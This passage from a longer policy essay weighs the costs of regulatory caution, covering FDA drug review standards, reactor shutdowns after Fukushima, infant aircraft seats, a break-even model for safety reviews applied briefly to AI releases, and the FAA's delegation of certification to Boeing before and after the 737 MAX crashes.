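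The main weakness of the study is that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists other changes from about the same time. Thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid of lawsuits. Better science had made safety testing more elaborate, and companies might have done more of it without being told to. The discoveries of the 1950s may also have used up the easier opportunities. Grabowski and colleagues proposed a comparison with Britain, which had looser rules, since a shortage of good ideas should have affected both countries. Research of this kind in the 1970s still found that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline.

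The FDA also objected that the drugs Americans lost were unimportant, but this is less convincing. Grabowski and colleagues note that most academic lists of important new drugs also show a decline, and that new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent over the same periods. If companies had only stopped launching unimportant drugs, that share should have held up better.

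Hostile senators at the 1973 hearings attacked Peltzman for treating sales as a sign of medical value and gave him little chance to explain himself, but their criticism was fair. Doctors choose the drugs their patients take, and neither can easily tell whether a patient would have recovered without them. Sales of a useless drug might therefore stay high for years, and Peltzman's test would miss the waste. He also checked evaluations by hospitals and medical panels, which partly answer the criticism. They suggested that fewer than one in ten new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962.

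Critics of the FDA still make stronger claims than Peltzman did. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a recent article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and has led to "six decades of lost lives." They are at least partly wrong about thalidomide. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market, but its distributor had supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors for experimental use. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten deformed babies were born to American women who had received the drug this way. At the time, the law did not require doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Congress addressed this kind of uncontrolled testing in the 1962 law. Peltzman studied only the first of the six decades, and the rules have changed since,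 notably in 1992, when Congress began charging companies fees to pay for faster reviews.

### How many false approvals are acceptable?

Wardell and Peltzman asked whether the FDA was too cautious overall, but it may be more useful to ask for which diseases it was too cautious. The FDA normally expects a company to design its trials so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that limit should be to do patients the least harm.

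An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. They assumed that half of the drugs entering a trial work and half do nothing except cause side effects. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is then:

½ × *a* × 0.07 + ½ × *b* × *s*

Here *a* is the chance of approving a useless drug and *b* is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The figure 0.07 is the average harm from medical treatment on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death), and *s* is the severity of the disease on the same scale. Relaxing the standard of proof raises *a* and lowers *b*. The best standard is the one at which relaxing it any further would do as much harm as good.

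| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Patients with pancreatic cancer lose far more by missing a good drug than by taking a useless one. For prostate cancer, the side effects of a useless drug outweigh the burden of the disease, so the approval standard should be stricter than it is. Isakov and colleagues' later estimates of the optimal false-positive rate are similar, at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

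*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, used Montazerhodjat and Lo's paper to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative" and that patients who die waiting for good drugs lie in an "invisible graveyard." The paper supports this for 20 of the 25 diseases it covers. For the other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, Montazerhodjat and Lo found the FDA's standard too lax. Those five make up about three quarters of all the cases in their table.

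The percentages for severe diseases are probably too high. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the cost of rejecting an effective drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, but many new cancer drugs extend life by only a few months. They also used the same figure for side effects in every disease, although cancer drugs are often unusually toxic. And if only one drug in ten worked, instead of the one in two they assumed, a looser standard would let through many more useless drugs. Their basic conclusion, that a single standard for all diseases is hard to defend, still holds.

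### Deaths from closing reactors

Caution can also cost lives when a government shuts down a technology already in use. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan's nuclear plants stopped operating and its power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In a 2019 paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, home to a little over a quarter of the population.

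"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concluded that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear reactors had killed more people than the Fukushima accident. But closing the other reactors could not have saved anyone at Fukushima, so the fair comparison is with the accidents those reactors might have had if they had kept running. Nobody knows how many people those would have killed. The government could also have reduced the deaths from higher prices by helping poorer households with their heating bills.

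Germany also decided after the accident to close its reactors sooner. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had mostly filled the gap. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from pollution. Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far smaller.

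World Nuclear News serves the nuclear industry, but the reasoning depends on what replaced the reactors, not on a favorable view of them. If Germany had closed coal plants first and replaced the reactors with wind and solar power, closing the reactors would have caused far fewer deaths. The estimate also has little bearing on a new reactor design awaiting a license, because German regulators had decades of experience with the closed plants.

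### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted the FAA to require a separate safety seat. The FAA agreed that infants are safer in one but refused to require it, because parents would have to buy another ticket and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

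The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimates the effects of requiring infants to fly in safety seats. The rule would raise the cost of a trip by 45 percent for the average family with an infant. The agency assumed that a third of these families would drive instead on trips of less than 500 miles, and 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Over ten years, families would switch 11.3 million trips to the road, about 14 percent of the total, and drive 6.4 billion more miles. Even after nearly halving the usual road death rate to allow for careful parents, the FAA expected 72 more people to die. Safety seats could have saved three infants on planes in the previous 32 years and none in the last 17, so the agency expected the rule to save about one.

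The FAA had to guess how many families would switch, and conceded that nobody knew the precise number. It replied that the case against the rule would hold even if it had overstated the deaths fivefold, and on its figures the rule would still cause 14 deaths for each infant it saved.

Instead of guessing how many families would switch from flying to driving, three pediatricians, Newman, Johnston and Grossman, had calculated how many would have to switch before the rule did more harm than good. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) gives their answer as 5 to 10 percent, which would cause about four extra road deaths over ten years and cancel out the four lives saved. The FAA's method would give 25 to 50 road deaths for the same amount of switching. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, although both imply the rule would be harmful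 if even a modest share of families drove.

AeroSafety World (2011) reported that neither side of the dispute conceded much at a safety board forum in December 2010, though both wanted airlines to encourage voluntary use of safety seats. In an editorial on the pediatricians' study, David Bishai of Johns Hopkins pointed out that an infant killed on the road because of the rule "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety." He favored having airlines supply safety seats and put infants next to seats that would otherwise be empty, which would protect many of them without making anyone pay more. This works less well on full flights, and by 2011 airlines were filling 83 percent of their seats.

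### A break-even calculation

The child-seat method works for any safety review. Suppose that 10,000 people would die because a review delayed a product by a year, and that approving a harmful version would kill 50,000. If *p* is the chance that the review catches such an error, the review saves 50,000 × *p* lives on average. It is worth having if that exceeds 10,000, which means *p* must be more than 20 percent.

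| Lives lost to the delay | Lives lost to a false approval | Break-even chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 12,500 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | Never worthwhile |

Shortening a review lowers the break-even chance in proportion, provided the review still catches as many errors. If a regulator can quickly notice harm and withdraw the product, a false approval does less harm, so a review beforehand is harder to justify. In the fourth row, early withdrawal limits the loss to a quarter of its original size.

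*p* is the chance that a product is dangerous and that reviewers catch the danger, though people often confuse it with the chance of danger alone. If a quarter of products are harmful and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, *p* is only 15 percent, and the review in the first row causes more deaths than it prevents.

The calculation slightly understates the case for review, because it counts 10,000 deaths for delaying any product, even a harmful one that would have saved nobody. If reviewers never miss a danger, correcting for this lowers the break-even chance from 20 percent to about 17 percent. The calculation overstates the case for review if reviewers sometimes reject good products altogether, because those losses last longer than a year.

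### When the argument holds

The argument that caution causes deaths depends on evidence that the delayed technology is beneficial. Wardell could point to British patients who were already taking the drugs, and Japanese reactors had produced electricity for decades. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether the delay causes any deaths, and one purpose of a review is to find out. Companies tend to be optimistic about their own products, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten of the compounds that drug companies tested on people became a new drug.

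There must also be no good substitute for the delayed product. If patients can take an older drug that works nearly as well, they lose only the difference in benefit. Poor substitutes make the delay more harmful, and officials may not notice people choosing them, as when families drive instead of flying. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA are incomplete if they ignore the unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the agency's control that patients use while they wait.

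The review also has to be what delays the product. A year-long review delays the benefits by a full year only if the product would otherwise have been ready and in wide use. If the factory is not finished, or insurers won't pay for the drug yet, much of the review overlaps with delays that would have happened anyway.

Finally, the regulator must be able to reverse the error before it does much damage. A drug company can stop selling a drug with a dangerous side effect, but that doesn't undo the harm to patients who have already taken it. Some harms take so long to appear that millions of people may have used the product by then.

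The Covid-19 vaccines met these conditions unusually well. Large trials had shown that they worked, the alternatives were much worse, and every month of waiting did visible harm. Mulligan estimated that speeding up their approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the wider economy. Critics of safety reviews have a weaker case when they cite the vaccines to argue for relaxing the rules on products without such trials.

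### Precaution against every option

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein, who reassessed Hirschman's scheme, made a related argument about people who defend reviews. The precautionary principle, in its strict form, holds that nobody should do anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein objected that, applied consistently, this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving a drug may kill patients, and so may withholding it. Running a reactor carries a risk of accident, and closing it may mean burning more coal.

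Sunstein argued that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. They focus on dangers that are easy to picture, and they pay more attention to losses from a change than to the benefits they miss by not changing. He still thought it could make sense to guard against the worst case when a danger could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, as long as officials also considered the downsides of the protection.

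His objection applies equally to the opposite rule, that governments should never delay anything that might save lives. Releasing a product early may also kill people, so that rule too forbids what it recommends.

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. His examples of what AI could fix included car crashes and pandemics.

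Not every delay to a technology causes deaths. Delaying a chatbot that writes advertisements is unlikely to kill anyone, and delaying a medical system that gives bad advice would save lives. It is much more plausible that some delays cause deaths, and how plausible depends on the product.

Researchers can compare a driverless car's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. If the car has driven enough miles and crashes much less often, the benefit is established. Much as with the drug lag, a regulator who then keeps the car off the road for a year is responsible for the crashes it would have avoided.

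The effect of delaying a general-purpose model is harder to judge, since most of the lives it might save depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. Doctors and scientists can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. A new drug still needs years of trials, whatever model helped to find it. Andreessen could fairly reply that a month lost at the start of a project can delay every later step by a month.

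Suppose AI will eventually lead to treatments that save 120,000 lives a year, and that holding back a model for a month delays all of them by a month. The hold then leads to 10,000 more deaths. If the worst error it might catch would kill a million people, the hold saves lives on balance when the chance of catching that error is above 1 percent. If researchers can use the model during the hold, so that treatments are delayed by only a quarter of a month, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. If the worst error would kill 20,000 people instead, the threshold is 50 percent for the full delay and 12.5 percent for the shorter one.

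Nobody has measured these quantities, and Andreessen did not estimate them. It would also be inconsistent to assume that a model is powerful enough to transform medicine but too weak to do much harm in the wrong hands. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing before release is stronger for models that can be downloaded.

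## What happened after aircraft makers were given more of their own certification?

The US government has delegated some aviation safety work almost since safety review began, and private individuals were testing and inspecting aircraft for it in the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA widened the range of work it could delegate to whole companies, and in 2012 and 2018 Congress encouraged it to use delegation more fully. After two crashes of a new Boeing airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the system. The FAA has since handed part of the work back to Boeing. Delegation was only one of the things that went wrong, so its effect has to be separated from the effects of Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's own decisions.

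### What each certificate covers

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for the finished aircraft. A design fault missed during type certification is present in every aircraft of that type, while a fault missed at either of the other two stages may affect only one aircraft.

Aircraft makers usually base new models on existing ones. If a new model is close enough to an old one, the FAA can amend the existing type certificate and review mainly what has changed. The agency can also waive some current rules if the maker shows an equivalent level of safety. Boeing's first 737 received its type certificate in 1967. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for Congress's research service, reports that the FAA has since approved a dozen amendments to that certificate and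 never required a completely new certification.

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines must report serious malfunctions. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect the aircraft, repair it, or change how pilots fly it.

### From chosen engineers to chosen companies

The FAA's certification service has always needed outside help. In 2021 it had about 1,350 staff and oversaw some 1,600 manufacturers. Under the older system, it mainly appointed individual representatives, often engineers who worked for the manufacturer. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff based on interviews with FAA and industry engineers, an FAA engineer with similar expertise supervised each representative, and appointments usually lasted a year, so the agency could drop someone by not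 renewing theirs.

Since the 1950s, companies had also done some delegated work, but only for limited purposes such as approving designs for small aircraft or major repairs. In the 1990s, the FAA asked an industry advisory group to design a single, broader scheme that was compatible with those of trading partners such as Europe and Canada. The FAA adopted the resulting scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company instead of a person. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, chooses the members and manages their work, while the FAA approves the unit's procedures and audits it.

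The FAA argued that delegating more certification work to manufacturers would free its own engineers for the tasks most critical to safety. The engineers' union objected that the agency would see less technical detail and that safety would decline over time. The FAA's argument depends on the agency knowing which tasks are critical, but much of what it knows about a new design comes from the manufacturer. If the company describes a dangerous feature as routine, the agency may delegate a task it meant to keep.

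How much the FAA can check also depends on how many staff it has. By early 2021 it had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf, or one for every 60. Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing required these employees to get permission before contacting the FAA.

### How Congress justified the 2012 and 2018 laws

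The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to assess its certification process. That May, the FAA set up a committee to do this, led jointly by an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and industry trade groups. The committee wanted the FAA to delegate every project unless it had a valid reason not to. In effect, an FAA engineer who wanted to examine something would have to justify it. The committee said that more delegation would reduce "the time, burden, and cost impact on industry." It also proposed a seven-year transition, after which companies would certify their own aircraft.

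By 2016 Bahrami was a vice president of the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, and by 2020 he had returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. This isn't evidence that he acted improperly. Few people outside the agency and the companies understand certification well, so some movement between them is hard to avoid. But because of that movement, the people who judged how much to delegate had often worked for both the regulator and the industry.

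In 2015 the FAA adopted a plan to make full use of delegation, and from 2016 it tracked progress on a scorecard developed with industry. One goal was for companies to report a larger share of violations themselves each year, and for the FAA to find a smaller share. The score would improve if companies policed themselves better, but also if FAA inspectors looked less hard.

The competitor argument became prominent in the 2018 debate, including the House speeches of April 26, printed in the Congressional Record's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018* (2018). Bill Shuster, the Republican who chaired the transportation committee, said the bill cut red tape to help manufacturers get products to market on time and stay competitive. Peter DeFazio, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would help them introduce products more quickly and stay ahead of the market, "but they will still be certified safe."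 Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Boeing's home region in Washington State, said the reforms were desperately needed for American manufacturers to compete globally. The final law, which the president signed that October, required the FAA to set targets for streamlining certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

DeFazio took safety seriously. In the same speech, he demanded answers about the FAA's supervision of a low-cost airline and recalled his long campaign to end the agency's duty to promote the industry. He and Larsen later led the House investigation of the 737 MAX.

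The argument that slow reviews help foreign competitors is stronger for airliners than for products that every seller must take to the same regulator. The FAA generally accepts European certification of Airbus aircraft, and European countries generally accept the FAA's certification of Boeing's. Each company therefore depends mostly on its own regulator, and a slow FAA delays Boeing more than Airbus. But Shuster, DeFazio and Larsen did not say how much slower the FAA was than its European counterpart, or how many sales had been lost as a result. Without such figures, nobody could later check whether the law had done what they promised.

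### The 737 MAX

By the time of that debate, the FAA had already certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the aircraft that would test the system. Boeing developed it in response to the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main rival, and applied for certification in 2012. The A320neo entered service in early 2016. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that competition with Airbus put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

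The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which made the aircraft less stable and liable to pitch its nose up in some unusual conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

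The FAA knew little about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe it as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, two months after the first test flight. In September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer to Boeing, including the logic that governed MCAS.

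In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the agency. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to report the test and did not do so.

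The FAA certified the MAX on March 8, 2017. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The FAA first received a full explanation of it in January 2019, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose audits Elias summarizes.

### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

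On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again failed, and MCAS activated four times.

The airlines and their suppliers also made mistakes. A Florida repair shop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. Investigators dismissed the photographs a mechanic supplied as proof of the repair because they showed a different aircraft. But pilot inexperience does not explain the first crash, since the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200.

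### How much of this was delegation?

The 2018 law cannot have caused the crashes, because the president signed it 19 months after the FAA certified the MAX and about three weeks before the first crash. The crashes are evidence about the ODA system of 2005, and perhaps about the push for fuller delegation after 2012, which was under way when the FAA delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing.

The best evidence against delegation is that an employee working on the FAA's behalf raised concerns in 2016, had identified the two features that later led to the crashes, and never told the agency. Under the older system, an individual representative would have had an FAA engineer to report to. In a survey of Boeing's ODA unit that year, almost 40 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The inspector general also concluded that the unit lacked adequate independence.

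Other evidence suggests that the flaw might have passed certification even if the FAA had done the work itself. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Such deception could have misled FAA engineers as well as an ODA unit. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which handled new technology added to an old design poorly.

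The FAA also made errors that had nothing to do with delegation. Michael Collins told the Senate Commerce Committee that an engineer he had worked with at the FAA had warned managers that the lithium battery on Boeing's 787 needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the 787 without one, grounded it after battery fires, and then required a steel box around the battery.

Delegation probably made MCAS easier to overlook, but we can't tell whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had done the work itself. The FAA would have needed to know that the software could act repeatedly on one bad sensor, and an engineer there would have needed enough time to consider what would happen if it did.

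### The FAA's own estimate of the risk

Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots to follow if the nose kept pitching down. By late November, the agency had estimated that without a redesign of the software, there would be about 15 crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. The expected rate was 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of one death per ten million.

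The FAA decided that Boeing had to redesign the software but that the new procedure would control the risk until July 2019. The second crash happened in March 2019. The FAA's decision had relied on pilots recognizing the fault and reacting in time, which Boeing's own test pilot had failed to do.

On March 11, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told foreign regulators that it expected to order design changes by April. On March 12 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had so far found no basis for grounding the aircraft. On March 13 the FAA grounded the MAX after noticing similarities between the two crashes.

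Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe to get it certified, but the FAA then acted as though someone had to show that it was dangerous before grounding it. The agency's own estimate had already shown this four months earlier. Grounding the MAX would not have caused many deaths, because passengers could have flown on older 737s, which had a far better safety record.

### The MAX compared with earlier 737s

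The 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights when the FAA grounded it. Two of them ended in fatal crashes, a rate of about four per million flights. The previous generation of the 737 had about one fatal accident per ten million flights, and the original 1960s models had about one per million.

Two crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely, and are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per million flights. The MAX might therefore have been safer than the first 737s, but even the lowest rate in that range is about five times that of the generation it replaced.

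On the same figures, if the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of at least one fatal crash in half a million flights would have been about 1 in 20, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 800. After the Lion Air crash, someone who looked only at the accident count could reasonably have called it bad luck, but that explanation was much less plausible after the second crash. The FAA also knew how the aircraft had failed, so it didn't need a second crash to see that this could happen again.

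The MAX's clean record in its first 17 months was even weaker evidence that it was safe, because an aircraft that has made *n* flights without an accident may still have an accident rate as high as about 3/*n* per flight.

### Lost trust abroad

Regulators normally accept one another's certificates, so an American approval lets Boeing sell in most of the world. In March 2019 China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Several foreign regulators then reviewed the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the FAA's conclusions.

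The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Brazil, Canada and Europe approved it by the end of January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until 2023. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

In 2018 Larsen said that the House bill would keep the FAA's certification "the gold standard abroad." Foreign trust in the FAA is a competitive advantage for Boeing, and the MAX crashes damaged that trust. A few more months of testing in 2016 would have lost Boeing some sales to Airbus, but those losses would probably have been much smaller than the cost of the grounding. Still, most aircraft that go through a quick certification don't crash. A full assessment of delegation would also count the time it saved on those aircraft, but no such count seems to exist.

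### Two verdicts on delegation

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight, and that the structure of that oversight created conflicts of interest for Boeing employees who represented the agency. It called the result regulatory capture and cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of those who replied doubted that the agency would address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much.

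A Special Committee appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao reached a different view in January 2020. It found the FAA's process generally rigorous and considered delegation appropriate and effective. In its opinion, a completely new type certification would not have made the MAX safer. It recommended closer study of how a changed part affects the systems around it and how small changes add up over the years.

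Neither the House investigation nor the Special Committee was neutral. Democratic staff wrote the House findings under a Republican administration, and the Special Committee reported to the department that oversees the FAA. But Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee also found serious lapses at the FAA when they investigated in 2020. Among other things, they reported that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

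The two verdicts partly agree. The Special Committee also wanted ODA units to be completely independent when they acted for the FAA, and wanted industry to remove undue pressure on them. The House staff wanted stronger oversight. The two verdicts differ mainly over whether rules and supervision can make employees independent enough of the company that pays them.

### Two decades of safer airlines

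Flying on American airlines became much safer while delegation expanded. The FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018. A passenger's death on a Southwest flight in April 2018 was the first such death on an American airline since 2009.

This is strong evidence against the claim that delegation makes flying dangerous in general, but weaker evidence about ODA. The FAA adopted ODA in 2005 and gave existing organizations until about 2009 to move to it, so roughly half of the improvement came earlier. Most airliners in service in 2018 also had designs that the FAA had approved before then. If the record supports any form of delegation, it is mainly the older one, in which the FAA chose and supervised individuals.

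American figures also leave out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. Many other things made flying safer over this period, including better engines and training, so the accident rate might have fallen even without delegation.

### Small aircraft

In December 2016, the FAA also loosened its rules for small aircraft. It stopped prescribing each feature in detail and now lets makers meet design standards that industry groups write and the agency approves. Supporters said the old rules had made modern safety equipment so expensive to certify that pilots kept flying older, more dangerous aircraft without it.

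This reform may well have been harmless or beneficial. The FAA still has to approve the standards, and many owners of small aircraft fly themselves, so they bear much of the risk and have a reason to learn about it. But the evidence is limited. Elias noted in 2021 that most small aircraft in use had been certified under the earlier rules. A change in the accident rate would therefore be weak evidence about the new rules until more of the fleet is certified under them. The large improvement that supporters hoped for would also take years to appear.

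### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It repealed the two provisions of the 2018 act that had set targets for streamlining. It also ended the FAA's authority to let approved companies certify their own designs, which the 2012 committee had hoped would be the eventual result of delegation. FAA employees can no longer earn bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

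Makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any software that compensates for poor handling, and face penalties of up to $1 million for each failure to do so. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about such systems until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. If these rules had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to disclose its MCAS software in detail, and the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

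Congress kept ODA but restored some features of the older system.

| | Individual representative | ODA member before the 2020 act | ODA member under the 2020 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | FAA | Company | Company nominates, FAA approves or rejects |
| Who supervises them | An FAA engineer in the same field | Company | Company, with an FAA adviser at large manufacturers |
| Protection from pressure | FAA adviser | Company's own procedures | Interference by supervisors is illegal |

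The FAA needs staff to carry out these changes. Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts, but the agency missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing its workforce. A year after the act passed, the FAA had not yet proposed the rule requiring manufacturers to run formal safety management systems.

Closer scrutiny also coincided with much longer certification times. The first MAX took about 14 months from its first flight to certification. The smaller MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, and the FAA approved it only in August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the delay to technical problems as well as tougher regulators. The larger MAX 10 was approved in October, after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Airlines could use other models in the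 meantime, so the harm was mostly commercial, though real for Boeing. Supporters of the 2018 bill had wanted to prevent this kind of delay.

### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a door-sized panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Nobody died. Bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. The design was sound, but factory workers had not assembled the aircraft correctly.

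The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The production limit was a far more serious penalty, since the fines were a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

*FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes Boeing's loss of the right to issue airworthiness certificates as part of the crackdown after the door plug blowout. According to the FAA, it took back this power earlier, in 2019 for the MAX, after the crashes, and in 2022 for the 787, because of production problems. The Alaska aircraft was delivered in late 2023, so the FAA had issued its airworthiness certificate, and the agency's final check had not revealed the missing bolts.

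This complicates both sides' arguments. The regulator had taken a task back from the manufacturer and still missed a dangerous defect, since an inspector of a finished aircraft can't easily see behind the cabin wall. But Boeing's own quality control had also failed, five years after the crashes and three years after Congress acted.

### The FAA returns the power to Boeing

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the company and the agency certifying aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to spend more time on the production process.

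On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week. It based the decision on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" whether its own staff or Boeing's issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It promised to keep auditing Boeing and watching critical assembly work. By then it had also raised the production limit to 47 aircraft a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

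The FAA offered better evidence here than Congress had in 2012 or 2018. It tried a limited version of delegation and compared the results with its own, instead of arguing that delegation should work. Alternating weeks is also a sensible design, because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factory over the same period.

The comparison still has limits. The FAA's announcement did not include the number of defects each side found. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their work with its own, and they may be less careful once it stops. The trial also could not detect faults that both sides miss. The door plug is an example, since the FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate. Passengers could be safer with Boeing signing the final certificate if the FAA really moves its inspectors to earlier stages of assembly and this helps them find such faults.

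The decision covers only the last of the three certificates, so it does not restore the arrangement under which the FAA approved the faulty design of MCAS. However, Boeing's employees still do design work on the FAA's behalf, under the stricter rules of the 2020 act, because the agency renewed the company's ODA for three years in May 2025.

In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that the office cited the door plug and recent reports of shortcomings.

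## What happened after drug reviews were given deadlines and shortcuts?

Congress loosened drug review differently from aircraft certification, leaving the FDA to decide on every new drug. From 1992 the agency had to meet deadlines for most of these decisions, and drug companies began paying fees to fund the extra reviewers this required. That year the FDA also created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. Later shortcuts have gone further. The FDA has approved hundreds of drugs under these rules, so researchers can compare them statistically, whereas two plane crashes are too few for that.

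### What the fee law changed

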